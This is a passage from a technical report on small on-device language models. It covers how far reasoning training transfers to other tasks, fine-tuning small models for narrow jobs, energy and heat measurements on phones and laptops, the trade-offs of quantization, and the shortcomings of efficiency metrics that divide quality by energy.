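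Instruction following improves especially well with training. Liquid AI's *LFM2-2.6B-Exp* model card describes training an existing model further with only reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat DeepSeek R1-0528, which is 263 times larger, on IFBench.

Liquid AI's results for two models, each tested with and without reasoning, help show how far reasoning carries over to other tasks. LFM2.5 1.2B has a separately trained version for each setting, while Qwen3 1.7B is a single model with two modes.

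| Test | LFM2.5 1.2B, without → with reasoning | Qwen3 1.7B, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63 → 88 | 70 → 82 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 14 → 32 | 9 → 36 |
| BFCL v3 (tool calling) | 49 → 57 | 46 → 55 |
| IFBench (precise constraints) | 47 → 45 | 21 → 26 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 39 → 38 | 35 → 37 |

Both models improved greatly in mathematics and somewhat in tool calling, but hardly at all in science. On factual questions, Liquid AI's reasoning version did worse than the one without reasoning. Liquid AI's announcement says the reasoning version "shines" at programming, but the model card, *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking*, recommends against using it for programming.

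The larger LFM2.5-2.6B shows a similar pattern. Liquid AI reports that the model beat Qwen3.5-9B on every test of following instructions, but scored 59 against 70 on a programming test. It was trained on agent tasks, yet scored 5.67 out of 100 on τ³-Bench Banking, a test of agents. The four larger models in the comparison scored even lower, so a few billion more parameters would not have fixed the low score.

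These comparisons are only indirect evidence about transfer, because many of the tests resemble the training. A better experiment would exclude a whole type of task from training and test the model on it. Until someone does that for a model of this size, a high score in mathematics is a poor reason to trust the model with an unfamiliar kind of work.

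## Narrow tasks on which small models hold up

A developer who knows what work a model will do can train it for that work alone. Suppose a shop wants to sort customer emails into orders, returns and complaints. The answer is a single word, so the model can't invent details, become incoherent or get stuck in a loop. Everything it needs is in the email, so it doesn't have to recall rare facts. Training on a few thousand emails that staff have already sorted can teach it how the shop distinguishes a return from a complaint.

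The model can still choose the wrong word, but the shop can learn the error rate before relying on it by comparing the model's choices with those of staff on a few hundred new emails. Open-ended answers are much harder to check this way.

### Naming the relation between two things

The most detailed evidence comes from relation extraction. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas gave models a sentence with two marked names and asked how the two were related. If the sentence says someone graduated from a high school, the right label for the person and the school is "educatedAt".

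They fine-tuned five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters on general text such as news and Wikipedia, on literary text, or on both. They trained each model with and without two worked examples in the prompt, for 30 versions in all. Each version trained on up to 200,000 labeled examples, which took at most about 22 hours on one consumer graphics card. The models ran with 4-bit weights, so the scores include any loss from quantization.

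The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported relations that were right) and recall (the share of actual relations that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Models get no credit for correctly answering "no relation". In one dataset, 79% of the test examples have no relation, so a model that always gave that answer would otherwise score well. The table shows averages over seven general datasets for the models trained on general text.

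| Model | No examples in the prompt | Two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.527 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.714 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.277 | 0.824 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.819 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.821 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.4 (not fine-tuned) | 0.693 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (not fine-tuned) | 0.662 | not tested |

With two examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored within 0.016 of the best 3-billion-parameter model and matched the Qwen model six times its size. Size matters much less on this task than for recalling facts. All five small models also beat both large commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

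However, the comparison favored the small models. They had trained on examples from the same datasets as the test, so they had learned each dataset's labels and how its annotators chose between similar ones. The commercial models were given a list of allowed labels but no examples, and GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning. An answer that described the right relation in words not on the list counted as wrong.

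Results on literary text suggest that learning the annotators' habits can improve a model's score considerably. On a dataset with human labels, the best small model on literary text scored 0.917 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.832. On a dataset of fiction labeled by GPT-4o, the small model scored 0.749 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324. The fiction dataset has many more labels, which makes it harder for any model, but the small model had also trained on thousands of examples GPT-4o had labeled.

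The worked examples also gave the small models an advantage. When neither side had examples, Qwen2.5 0.5B led GPT-5.4 by only 0.021. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version once and treat gaps below 0.03 as suggestive, so this result is close to a tie. Llama 3.2 3B still led GPT-5.4 by 0.128.

The study therefore shows that a team with plenty of labeled data can get better results by training a small model than by prompting a large one without examples. It doesn't show that the small model would still do better if the large one received the same training, or even a few examples in its prompt.

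A model also doesn't need to write text to have this advantage. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that can only pick from a fixed list of labels, averaged 0.826 with 125 million parameters after training on each dataset separately. A developer who needs only labels may not need a generative language model.

Fine-tuning sometimes produced very poor results. Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.277 without examples in the prompt because it answered with labels from the wrong datasets. One version of SmolLM3 3B scored zero because it produced reasoning markers instead of a label. Neither problem occurred in the versions with two examples in the prompt.

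### Classification and phone commands

*Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) reports a similar result. A fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 83.5% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The gap is small, and the comparison is somewhat fairer because the larger model saw a few examples in its prompt.

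*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, reports a larger gap. ConfliBERT, a classifier with 110 million parameters, scored an F1 of 0.831 after training on thousands of labeled texts. DeepSeek V3.2, with about 685 billion parameters, scored 0.665 from a general prompt, again with no training on the task.

Phone commands are a slightly wider task because the model has to choose an action and fill in details such as a phone number. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) trained a 270-million-parameter Google model on fifteen actions, such as taking a screenshot or sending a text message. They used about 9,500 example conversations written by a larger model and kept a tenth of them for testing. Training raised the share of fully correct commands from 29.3% to 76.5%.

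The trained model always chose the right actions, so all its errors were in the details of the commands. Many of these errors were missing optional settings that the phone could fill in itself. Under a looser scoring rule that allows such omissions, the model scored 100%. But that rule also allows a command to leave out the body of a text message or email, because the command format treats it as optional. The share of commands that would satisfy a user is probably between the two scores.

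*SimpleTool* (2026) used a different set of seven phone actions released by Google. Fine-tuning raised the score of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.3% to 86.2%, slightly above Qwen3 4B's 83.7%. Training took less than three hours on one data-center graphics processor.

### Where specialization failed

A specialized model can do very badly when its task changes slightly. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee tested four versions of the Google model on both sets of phone actions.

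| Version | Google's seven actions | The fifteen new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| Trained on Google's seven | 90.3% | 17.2% |
| Trained on the fifteen | 60.2% | 76.5% |
| Trained on both | 82.3% | 76.5% |

Google's specialist did worse on the new actions than the original model, probably because it kept producing the commands it was trained on. It scored 95.3% on turning on the flashlight when the command was "turn_on_flashlight", but 6.8% on the same action when the command was "turnOn_light". About a third of the new requests involved several actions at once, which may explain part of the drop. Training on both sets fixed most of the problem but lowered the score on Google's actions by 8 percentage points.

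Even a very simple task can be too hard for a small model without training. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five models below 2 billion parameters on 100 tool calls. Each prompt named the tool and gave every value, so the models only had to copy them into JSON. Qwen2.5 1.5B did best, at 79%, after software removed any extra text around the JSON. Only 5 of the 1,000 replies were valid before that cleanup. The models were old and several had not been trained to follow instructions, so newer ones would probably do better.

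Making the task smaller can help a developer who has no training data. The mobile game in *Less Is More* originally had a small model invent a word, its category, its difficulty and five hints. Early on, 30% to 50% of the words had the wrong number of letters. Better prompts cut this to 10% to 15%. The developer then took the words from a prepared list and had the model write only three short hints. This eliminated the length errors and gave the model fewer chances to fail. The game also had stock hints as a fallback.

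Fine-tuning may not be enough when the output is free text. *KoGEC* (2025) trained two translation models to correct Korean grammar. The 3.3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o, but the 600-million-parameter one performed poorly. *KoGEC* concludes that the task needs at least 3.3 billion parameters, but it tested only two sizes, so the true minimum could be anywhere between them. Correcting a sentence requires writing a whole new one, so the model has many more ways to go wrong than when it picks a label.

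### The case for small models in agents

An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a job in many steps, often by calling tools. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues argue that small models can handle most of these steps. They count most models below 10 billion parameters as small, so their case is weaker for models below 3 billion.

One argument for using small models in agents is that an agent uses little of a large model's ability. Its prompts restrict the model to a few repeated jobs, such as turning a request into a command. The software that reads the output usually requires one fixed format, which a developer can train a small model to produce. An agent can also use different models for different steps, so a large model can still handle the difficult steps.

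Agents also produce their own training data, because every call pairs a prompt with an answer. Belcak and colleagues suggest recording these calls, removing private information and grouping them into recurring tasks. The developer would then fine-tune a small model for each task and retrain it as the agent's work changes. For each task, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough for fine-tuning.

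Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company. They put the figure at 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on what each agent does, without replacing the calls and measuring the results.

One objection is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can fine-tune the small model or give it more time to reason, and that agents split jobs into steps too simple to need deeper understanding. The relation-extraction results support the point about fine-tuning. But developers can fine-tune some large models too, and splitting up a job well may require a large model.

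Another objection is that a specialized model may cost more per request, because it may sit idle for much of the day while a provider can keep one large model busy with requests from many customers. This matters less on a phone, where the developer has no server to keep busy. Belcak and colleagues accept that which option is cheaper depends on the case. They also concede that large models may stay dominant simply because the industry has already invested so much in them.

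A more serious problem for small models is that errors compound over the many steps of a job, as described earlier. An agent's prompt also tends to grow as the agent adds each step's result, and *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) notes that long prompts hurt small models more than the largest ones. *AgenticQwen* (2026) trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters for agent work and found that even these still struggled with very open-ended tasks and long prompts.

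Sharma and Mehta also favor small models as the default in agents, but would keep large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgments and combining long texts. This division is reasonable because the evidence for small models is much stronger for single, well-defined steps than for running a whole job.

### A test for narrowness

These cases suggest four questions to ask before giving a task to a small model:

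1. **Can you list the acceptable answers, or check them with a simple program?** Email categories and phone commands pass. Summaries and grammar correction don't.
2. **Does the input contain everything needed for the answer?** If the model has to supply a date or a name from memory, its size becomes a serious limit.
3. **Do you have thousands of examples that resemble the real inputs?** The successful cases above used from several thousand to 200,000.
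4. **Will the task stay the same?** If someone adds or renames a command, the model may need retraining.

Small models can hold up even when a task has many possible answers. In the relation-extraction study, the number of labels barely correlated with F1 scores, and the fine-tuned models did better on a dataset with 268 relations than on one with four. They had trouble with rare labels, however, so each label needs enough examples.

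Even when a task passes all four questions, the model still needs to be tested on real inputs it hasn't seen. Synthetic requests, like those in the phone-command study, may be tidier than what people type or say. If a model scores 90% on 300 real examples, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a poor model, but not to choose between two good ones whose scores differ by a point.

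## What an answer costs in joules and seconds

Even a small model that does its job well uses battery charge and takes time to answer when it runs on a phone. The amount of charge and time depends on how much text the model writes.

### Energy per token times tokens

Energy is power multiplied by time, and the time a model spends writing is the number of tokens divided by its speed. This gives

energy per answer = (power ÷ speed) × tokens = energy per token × tokens

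Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran a 4-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B on a laptop. The graphics chip drew 34.1 watts and generated 131.7 tokens per second, using 0.26 joules per token. The model's answer, a 1,789-token essay on consciousness, used 463 joules.

Reading the prompt took another 2 seconds and 68 joules. Including that energy raises the figure to 0.30 joules per generated token. The prompt accounts for a far larger share of the energy when a user pastes in a long document and asks for a one-word answer.

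### Why larger models use more energy per token

For each token it generates, a processor reads the active weights and the KV cache from memory. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, express the memory traffic for each token as

bytes per token = W/B + K(L + 1)

W is the size of the active weights, B is the number of answers the processor generates at once, K is the size of one token's cache entry and L is the number of tokens so far. The extra 1 accounts for writing the new token's entry.

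On a phone with one user, B is 1 and the weights usually make up most of the data read from memory. Qwen2.5 1.5B takes up about 0.9 GB at 4 bits, and each cache entry about 29 kilobytes at 16 bits. After 2,048 tokens, the processor reads 0.9 GB of weights and 0.06 GB of cache for each new token. The cache becomes as large as the weights at around 32,000 tokens, the longest text the model accepts.

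Niu and colleagues measured memory traffic on data-center chips and found that it matched the formula to within a fraction of a percent. They then modeled energy per token as a fixed amount plus separate contributions from the weights, the cache and the time each token took. On one type of chip, the energy estimates were off by at most 2.1% for settings not used to fit the model. When the estimates used memory traffic alone, the largest error was 28% to 35%, depending on the language model, and when they used time alone, it was 11% to 29%. A slow chip therefore uses more energy than would be expected from its memory traffic, because it draws power for longer.

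The smallest model in that study has 7 billion parameters, and all the models ran at 16-bit precision. Niu and colleagues also fitted the constants separately for each model and machine, so the formula doesn't predict how much energy a smaller model would save.

A mixture-of-experts model's energy use per token should depend more on its active weights than on its stored ones. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran two large models at 4 bits on similar servers. A typical attempt with a Qwen3 model, which stores 30.5 billion parameters but activates 3.3 billion, used 2.7 joules per token. A typical attempt with Devstral Small 2, which activates all of its 24 billion, used 10.1 joules per token, nearly four times as much.

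### A benchmark of energy without quality

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) measured models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4060 Ti. Each model answered each of 15 prompts three times. The prompts ranged from naming the capital of France to explaining how language models work.

| Model | Joules per token | Joules per answer | Tokens per second |
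|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 99 | 329 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.32 | 110 | 325 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.54 | 267 | 207 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, no reasoning | 0.62 | 319 | 170 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, reasoning | 0.64 | 2,244 | 171 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.17 | 377 | 115 |
| Phi-4 mini (3.8B) | 1.45 | 277 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.36 | 759 | 57 |

Mistral 7B has 14 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5 0.5B but used 8.6 times as much energy per token. Size explains much but not all of the ranking. Gemma 3 1B used two-thirds more energy per token than TinyLlama, which is about the same size. This may be due to differences in design, or to quantization, since each model ran at the software's default precision.

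Models rank differently by energy per answer than by energy per token. Phi-4 mini used more energy per token than Qwen2.5 3B but less per answer, because its answers were shorter. Turning on reasoning left Qwen3.5 0.8B's energy per token about the same but multiplied its energy per answer by seven. It then used three times as much energy per answer as Mistral 7B, a model almost nine times its size.

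Zähl and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right, so a model that gave short, wrong answers would do well in this table. They estimate that someone who asks 100 questions a day and gets 300-token answers would save about 6.7 kilowatt-hours a year by using the most efficient model instead of the least efficient. That is worth about €2, which is a weak reason to accept worse answers on a desktop computer.

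### Two similar models with very different answers

Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, did check whether the answers were correct. They gave 1,902 mathematics problems to models of about 4 billion parameters, slightly above this report's limit, and ran Qwen3 4B with its reasoning mode off. The table converts their energy figures from watt-hours to joules.

| Problems | Model | Right | Tokens per answer | Joules per answer | Joules per token |
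|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and statistics | Gemma 3 4B | 94.7% | 440 | 522 | 1.2 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 97.4% | 1,507 | 1,786 | 1.2 |
| Calculus | Gemma 3 4B | 86.4% | 502 | 698 | 1.4 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 79.4% | 1,485 | 1,764 | 1.2 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics | Gemma 3 4B | 67.5% | 361 | 504 | 1.4 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 78.3% | 1,518 | 1,991 | 1.3 |

Qwen3 used the same energy per token as Gemma or slightly less, but it wrote three to four times as many tokens and used 2.5 to 4 times as much energy per answer. It typically took 16 to 19 seconds to answer, compared with 7 to 9 for Gemma.

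The extra text did not reliably improve accuracy. Qwen3 was 11 percentage points more accurate on eighth-grade mathematics but 7 points less accurate on calculus. Short answers aren't always better either. Phi-3, the third model, used the least energy on the eighth-grade problems but got only 2.5% of them right. Powers and colleagues suspect that their prompt didn't suit that model.

### What the meter includes

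Both studies measured only the graphics card. A computer also uses energy for its main processor, memory, fans and power supply. Abkin and colleagues cite measurements from a server running agents, where readings from the graphics chip alone missed 41% to 45% of the energy.

Energy use is commonly measured at one of three boundaries: the chip that does most of the calculation, the processor packages together, or the whole device at its battery or power socket. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on several devices and could not use the same boundary for all of them.

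| Device | What the meter covered | Joules per generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an NVIDIA RTX 4050 | Graphics chip | 0.30 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H accelerator | Power supplied to the board | 0.27 |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | Battery, with the screen off | 0.15 |

The phone's energy figure is half the laptop's, but it covers only the 60 seconds the phone spent generating text, while the laptop's also includes reading the prompt. Because of a software setting, the phone had first spent 91 seconds reading the prompt. If it drew the same power throughout, each 646-token answer took about 240 joules, or 0.37 joules per token. The battery readings support this estimate. Over 20 answers, the phone used 7% of its roughly 19-watt-hour battery, which is also about 240 joules per answer.

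The Raspberry Pi figure is doubtful too. Tummalapalli and colleagues list an idle draw of about 3.5 watts for the system but report an average of 1.87 watts while it was generating text, probably because the meter missed part of the system. They warn against comparing the devices' energy figures, and these measurement gaps are large enough to reverse the devices' energy ranking.

### One user or a hundred

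A server can generate many answers at once, reading the weights once for all of them. In the formula for memory traffic, a batch of 100 answers cuts the weight traffic per token by 99%. The energy saving is smaller because each answer still needs its own cache.

*The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) measured the energy use of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each model ran at 2, 4 and 6 bits on a Pixel 8, an iPhone 14 and a server. Sending the server 100 prompts at once instead of one at a time cut its energy per token by 80% on average.

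Without batching, the server used more energy per token than either phone. With batching, it used 48% less than the iPhone and 65% less than the Pixel on average. Running a small model on a phone therefore saves energy compared with a private server used by one person, but not compared with a busy shared server.

The phone figures cover the whole device, while the server figures leave out cooling, networking and other overheads. Guégain and Coignion give allowances for these overheads and for the energy lost in a phone charger, which would shrink the busy server's advantage to about 26% over the iPhone and about 50% over the Pixel. A phone also uses some energy while it waits for the server's answer.

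### Battery life and battery wear

Guégain and Coignion's emissions figure for a 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B on the iPhone 14 implies about 0.25 joules per token. A 300-token answer would then take about 75 joules, and a full charge would cover roughly 600 answers if the phone did nothing else. The estimate is rough because their phone measurements varied widely between trials. Tummalapalli and colleagues project about 400 answers of 819 tokens each per charge for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro.

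Heavy use also wears the battery out. Guégain and Coignion assume that a battery lasts 1,000 full charges and that its owner then replaces the whole phone. They divide the emissions from making the phone by all the energy the battery delivers in that time. On this basis, a token generated on a phone causes five to seven times the emissions of one generated on a busy server. Manufacturing the phone accounts for 84% to 87% of the phone token's emissions.

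The result depends heavily on when people replace their phones. Replacing only the battery avoids most of these emissions, and running a model adds little if the owner replaces the phone every two years anyway, before the battery wears out. Running a model does wear the battery, but attributing all the emissions from making the phone to that wear gives something close to an upper limit.

### Heat

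Phones have no fans, so they slow down to avoid overheating. Tummalapalli and colleagues had each phone generate its essay 20 times, pausing for one second between runs. The iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40 tokens per second, dropped to about 25 by the third essay and ended at 24, which is 41% below its peak. The same 819-token essay took 20 seconds at the start and about 35 by the end.

The Galaxy S24 Ultra started more slowly, peaking at 12 tokens per second, but its speed dropped less. It settled about 15% below its peak and was 22% below it on the last essay. Tummalapalli and colleagues had turned off the phone's screen and limited how much text it processed at once, because it had throttled more severely in earlier runs. They tested only one phone of each type, with a single prompt.

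As the Samsung phone heated up over the 20 runs, it generated tokens more slowly, but its power draw fell by a larger proportion, from 1.9 to 1.2 watts, so each token took less energy at the end than at the start. A user who asks one question every few minutes may never notice the slowdown, but an agent that calls the model continuously will run at the lower speed.

### How good a model is within a minute

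A user may give up on a good answer that takes too long. Artificial Analysis published three sets of scores for its August 2026 phone benchmark, each with a different limit on the length of an answer. The one-minute scores mentioned earlier are one of these sets, and the minute doesn't include the time the model takes to process the prompt.

| Model | Up to 64,000 tokens | Up to 16,000 tokens | One minute |
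|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 64 | 63 | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 65 | 63 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 64 | 61 | 14 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | – | 58 | 47 |

The main ranking uses the 16,000-token limit. At Nanbeige's 14 tokens per second, an answer that long would take almost 20 minutes. If the phone drew 5 watts throughout, it would use about a tenth of a 15-watt-hour battery. The equal scores of 63 are therefore little help in judging which model is better on a phone.

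Some models also write far more than others to reach a similar score. Qwen3.5 9B generated 74.5 million tokens to complete the benchmark, while Google's Gemma 4 E4B generated 5.2 million and scored within two points of it. The published response times don't reflect this difference, because every model writes exactly 256 tokens in the speed test, however long its real answers are.

Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, developed and ran the speed tests. Artificial Analysis ran the quality tests and says it validated the speed-testing method. Liquid AI has also published its testing software, so others can repeat the measurements. Its role still matters for the one-minute scores, because a model's measured speed determines how much of its answer counts, and Liquid AI's own models took the top two places, with LFM2-2.6B-Exp second at 45. A small timing error could not explain Nanbeige's drop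 of 45 points, but a gap of a few points deserves an independent test.

The speed tests took place in a climate-controlled facility. On a phone that is already hot, a model would generate fewer tokens in a minute and might score lower still.

### What quantization saves

Storing weights in fewer bits means reading fewer bytes for each token. Husom, Goknil and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI*, tested 28 quantized versions of models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 4 and measured energy use with a hardware power meter. Compared with 16-bit weights, 3-bit and 4-bit weights cut energy use by up to 79% and response time by up to 69%.

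Storing weights in fewer bits doesn't always save energy, because the processor has to unpack compressed weights before using them. On both phones that Guégain and Coignion tested, 4-bit models used less energy on average than 2-bit ones. Going from 6 to 4 bits saved about a fifth of the energy. *Towards Green AI* found that two 8-bit methods used more energy than the original 32-bit models, while two others used less. A developer therefore has to measure the saving with the software that will run the model.

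### What quantization costs in quality

Rounding the weights adds small errors to every calculation. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of its original performance above chance each Qwen3 model kept after rounding.

| Bits per weight | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 101% | 101% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 71% | 81% | 95% | 98% |
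| 3 | 31% | 44% | 72% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 8% |

At 8 bits, no model lost measurable performance. At 4 bits, the usual choice for phones, the two models below 3 billion parameters lost 19% to 29% of their performance, while the larger ones lost 5% or less. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models introduce smaller errors in each layer and amplify them less from one layer to the next.

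The loss from quantization also depends on the task. At 3 bits, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept 70% of its performance on common-sense questions but only 39% on knowledge and 24% on reasoning. Heavy quantization therefore does the most harm to fact recall and reasoning, which small models already struggle with.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found the same pattern in arithmetic. Going from 8 to 4 bits cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5 0.5B from 21.3% to 12.8%, but that of a 32-billion-parameter model only from 73.1% to 72.7%.

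*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three Qwen3.5 models and found no clear difference. This doesn't conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results, in which models of the sizes the paper names, 4 and 9 billion parameters, also lost little at 4 bits.

Better quantization methods may reduce the loss for small models. When Zhou and colleagues compressed Qwen3 8B to 3 bits, simple rounding kept 38% of its performance and the best method kept 91%. But they tested the models below 3 billion parameters with only one method, which was middling. Developers can also simulate the rounding during training so that the model's weights adjust to it, but this requires training data and more computing power.

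Using 8 bits is simpler for a model this small. A 1.7-billion-parameter model needs a little under 2 GB at 8 bits, which many phones can hold. It generates text more slowly than the 4-bit version but avoids a performance loss that could be as large as a fifth.

### When cheaper tokens make a task more expensive

Quantization can also change how much a model writes. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) describes longer output as a hidden drawback of running reasoning models at low precision. Abkin and colleagues measured the effect on energy by having agents do 29 tasks, such as database queries and software repairs, at 4 and 8 bits. They used the two models described earlier, which have 30.5 billion and 24 billion parameters and are far larger than a phone model.

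The 4-bit versions used 6% to 16% less energy per token on average. To compare the energy of completed tasks, Abkin and colleagues multiplied three ratios of 4-bit to 8-bit values:

energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per completed task × overhead for tools and waiting

In one task, the Qwen agent had to summarize sales by customer type. The 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token and had 6% less overhead, but it generated 59% more tokens, so it used 29% more energy in total (0.86 × 0.94 × 1.59 = 1.29). Both versions succeeded in all ten attempts, but the 4-bit version had to resubmit its answer in six of them because it had left out a closing brace.

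Failed attempts add to the energy used without completing a task. Across all the database tasks, the 4-bit Qwen model submitted a wrong answer in 20 of 60 attempts, compared with 6 of 60 for the 8-bit version.

Abkin and colleagues then looked at tasks where the version that used less energy per token used more energy per completed task, by more than chance could explain. On those tasks, choosing by energy per token used a median of 66% more energy, and 3.5 times as much in the worst case. There were only three such tasks in each of three sets of runs, out of 21 to 26 that allowed a comparison. When they picked the tasks using half of the runs and measured the extra energy on the other half, the median for Qwen fell to between 31% and 45%. For Devstral, the version that used less energy per task in the first half also used less in the other half in only two of five cases.

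Averaged over all tasks, the 4-bit version used 17% more energy per completed task in one set of runs and 8% less in the other two. So 4 bits is often a reasonable choice for these models, but energy per token doesn't show which tasks it is a bad choice for.

These studies did not include the same comparison for agents below 3 billion parameters. Models that small lose more accuracy at 4 bits, so they may also make more failed attempts. A developer can check by counting the tokens used per completed task, including tokens from failed attempts, at both precisions. If 4 bits saves 14% of the energy per token, the saving disappears once each completed task needs about 16% more tokens.

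## What the ratios of quality to energy reward

Counting the tokens a model generates in failed attempts makes its energy figure depend on the quality of its answers. Most published measures combine quality and energy more simply, by dividing accuracy by energy or power and ranking models by the result. These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, and a model that does no better than guessing can score well on several of them.

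### The formulas

Let A be the share of questions a model answers correctly, E the mean energy it uses per answer in joules, and P its mean power draw in watts while answering.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per joule | A / E | Any harm a wrong answer does beyond wasting energy |
| Energy per correct answer | E / A | The same, because it is the inverse |
| Intelligence per watt | A / P | How long the answer takes |
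| Accuracy per watt-hour | Percentage correct / watt-hours for the whole test | Harm from wrong answers, and the number of questions in the test |
| Weighted composite | Weighted scores for quality, speed, energy and so on, combined | Poor quality, if the other scores are high enough |

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, proposed the per-watt measure and also report accuracy per joule. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compare 78 online services that run language models. They write energy per correct answer as

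energy per correct answer = energy per token × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy

This form penalizes a model for writing too much as well as for being wrong. The formula is more useful than the values Gao and colleagues calculate with it, because they estimate energy from each chip's rated power rather than measuring it. For one service, their results table gives 6.2 joules per correct answer, while their worked example gives about 670. They attribute the difference to an adjustment for serving many users at once.

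Any ratio of quality to energy sets how much energy a model must save to make up for extra errors. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and uses 900 joules per answer, or 1,000 joules per correct answer. A model that gets 45 right at 450 joules per answer has the same ratio. A model that gets only 10 right at 99 joules per answer ranks above both, at 990 joules per correct answer, even though it gets 90 questions wrong.

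That ranking makes sense for someone who can recognize a wrong answer without extra work and ask again. If each attempt uses E joules and has an independent chance A of being right, getting a right answer takes an average of 1/A attempts and E/A joules. Someone who can't tell which answers are wrong doesn't get this benefit from a low-energy model.

### One set of measurements, different winners

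In *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models*, Harada, Alba and Luque (2026) measured accuracy, time, memory and energy for six quantized models, four of them below 3 billion parameters. They ran the models on a desktop CPU and limited the cores, clock speed and memory to resemble five kinds of device. The laptop-class setting allowed eight cores at 2.5 gigahertz and 16 GB of memory.

The tests included 200 school word problems from GSM8K and 280 questions from MMLU-Pro, 20 from each of its 14 subjects. In the table, energy per correct answer is the energy per answer in the laptop-class setting divided by accuracy.

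| Model | GSM8K: joules per token | GSM8K: right | GSM8K: joules per correct answer | MMLU-Pro: right | MMLU-Pro: joules per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.44 | 2.5% | 5,790 | 9.6% | 2,435 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.60 | 53.5% | 372 | 28.2% | 1,761 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.89 | 9.5% | 1,677 | 13.9% | 2,672 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 0.88 | 24.0% | 941 | 25.4% | 1,962 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1.66 | 66.5% | 866 | 34.3% | 3,774 |
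| Mistral 7B | 2.73 | 29.0% | 3,148 | 34.6% | 3,822 |

On GSM8K, TinyLlama uses the least energy both per token and per answer (145 joules). But it gets almost nothing right, so each correct answer takes about 16 times as much energy as one from Qwen2.5 1.5B. TinyLlama solved only five problems, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Even at 6%, it would need more than six times Qwen's energy per correct answer. The ratio is useful here because it shows that TinyLlama's low energy use doesn't make up for its poor accuracy.

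The result is similar on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. TinyLlama used about 10,400 joules per working program and Qwen2.5 1.5B used 412.

MMLU-Pro gives a different result because its questions are multiple choice. TinyLlama got 27 of the 280 questions right, one fewer than the 28 expected from guessing among ten options. Yet it used less energy per correct answer than Phi-3-mini, which got 96 right, and it ranks third of the six models on this measure, ahead of the two most accurate.

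The most efficient model in a group can still be too inaccurate to use. Qwen2.5 1.5B has the best ratio on both tests, but it got 46.5% of the word problems and 72% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong.

These figures cover only the processor package. Adding a similar amount of power for the rest of the computer would penalize the slower models more and make TinyLlama look even better on MMLU-Pro.

### A guesser that uses almost no energy

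A program that picks one of ten options at random gets 10% of the questions right. If each guess uses a thousandth of a joule, the program uses 0.01 joules per correct answer, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Qwen2.5 1.5B uses. Making the program more efficient can bring this figure arbitrarily close to zero without making its answers more reliable.

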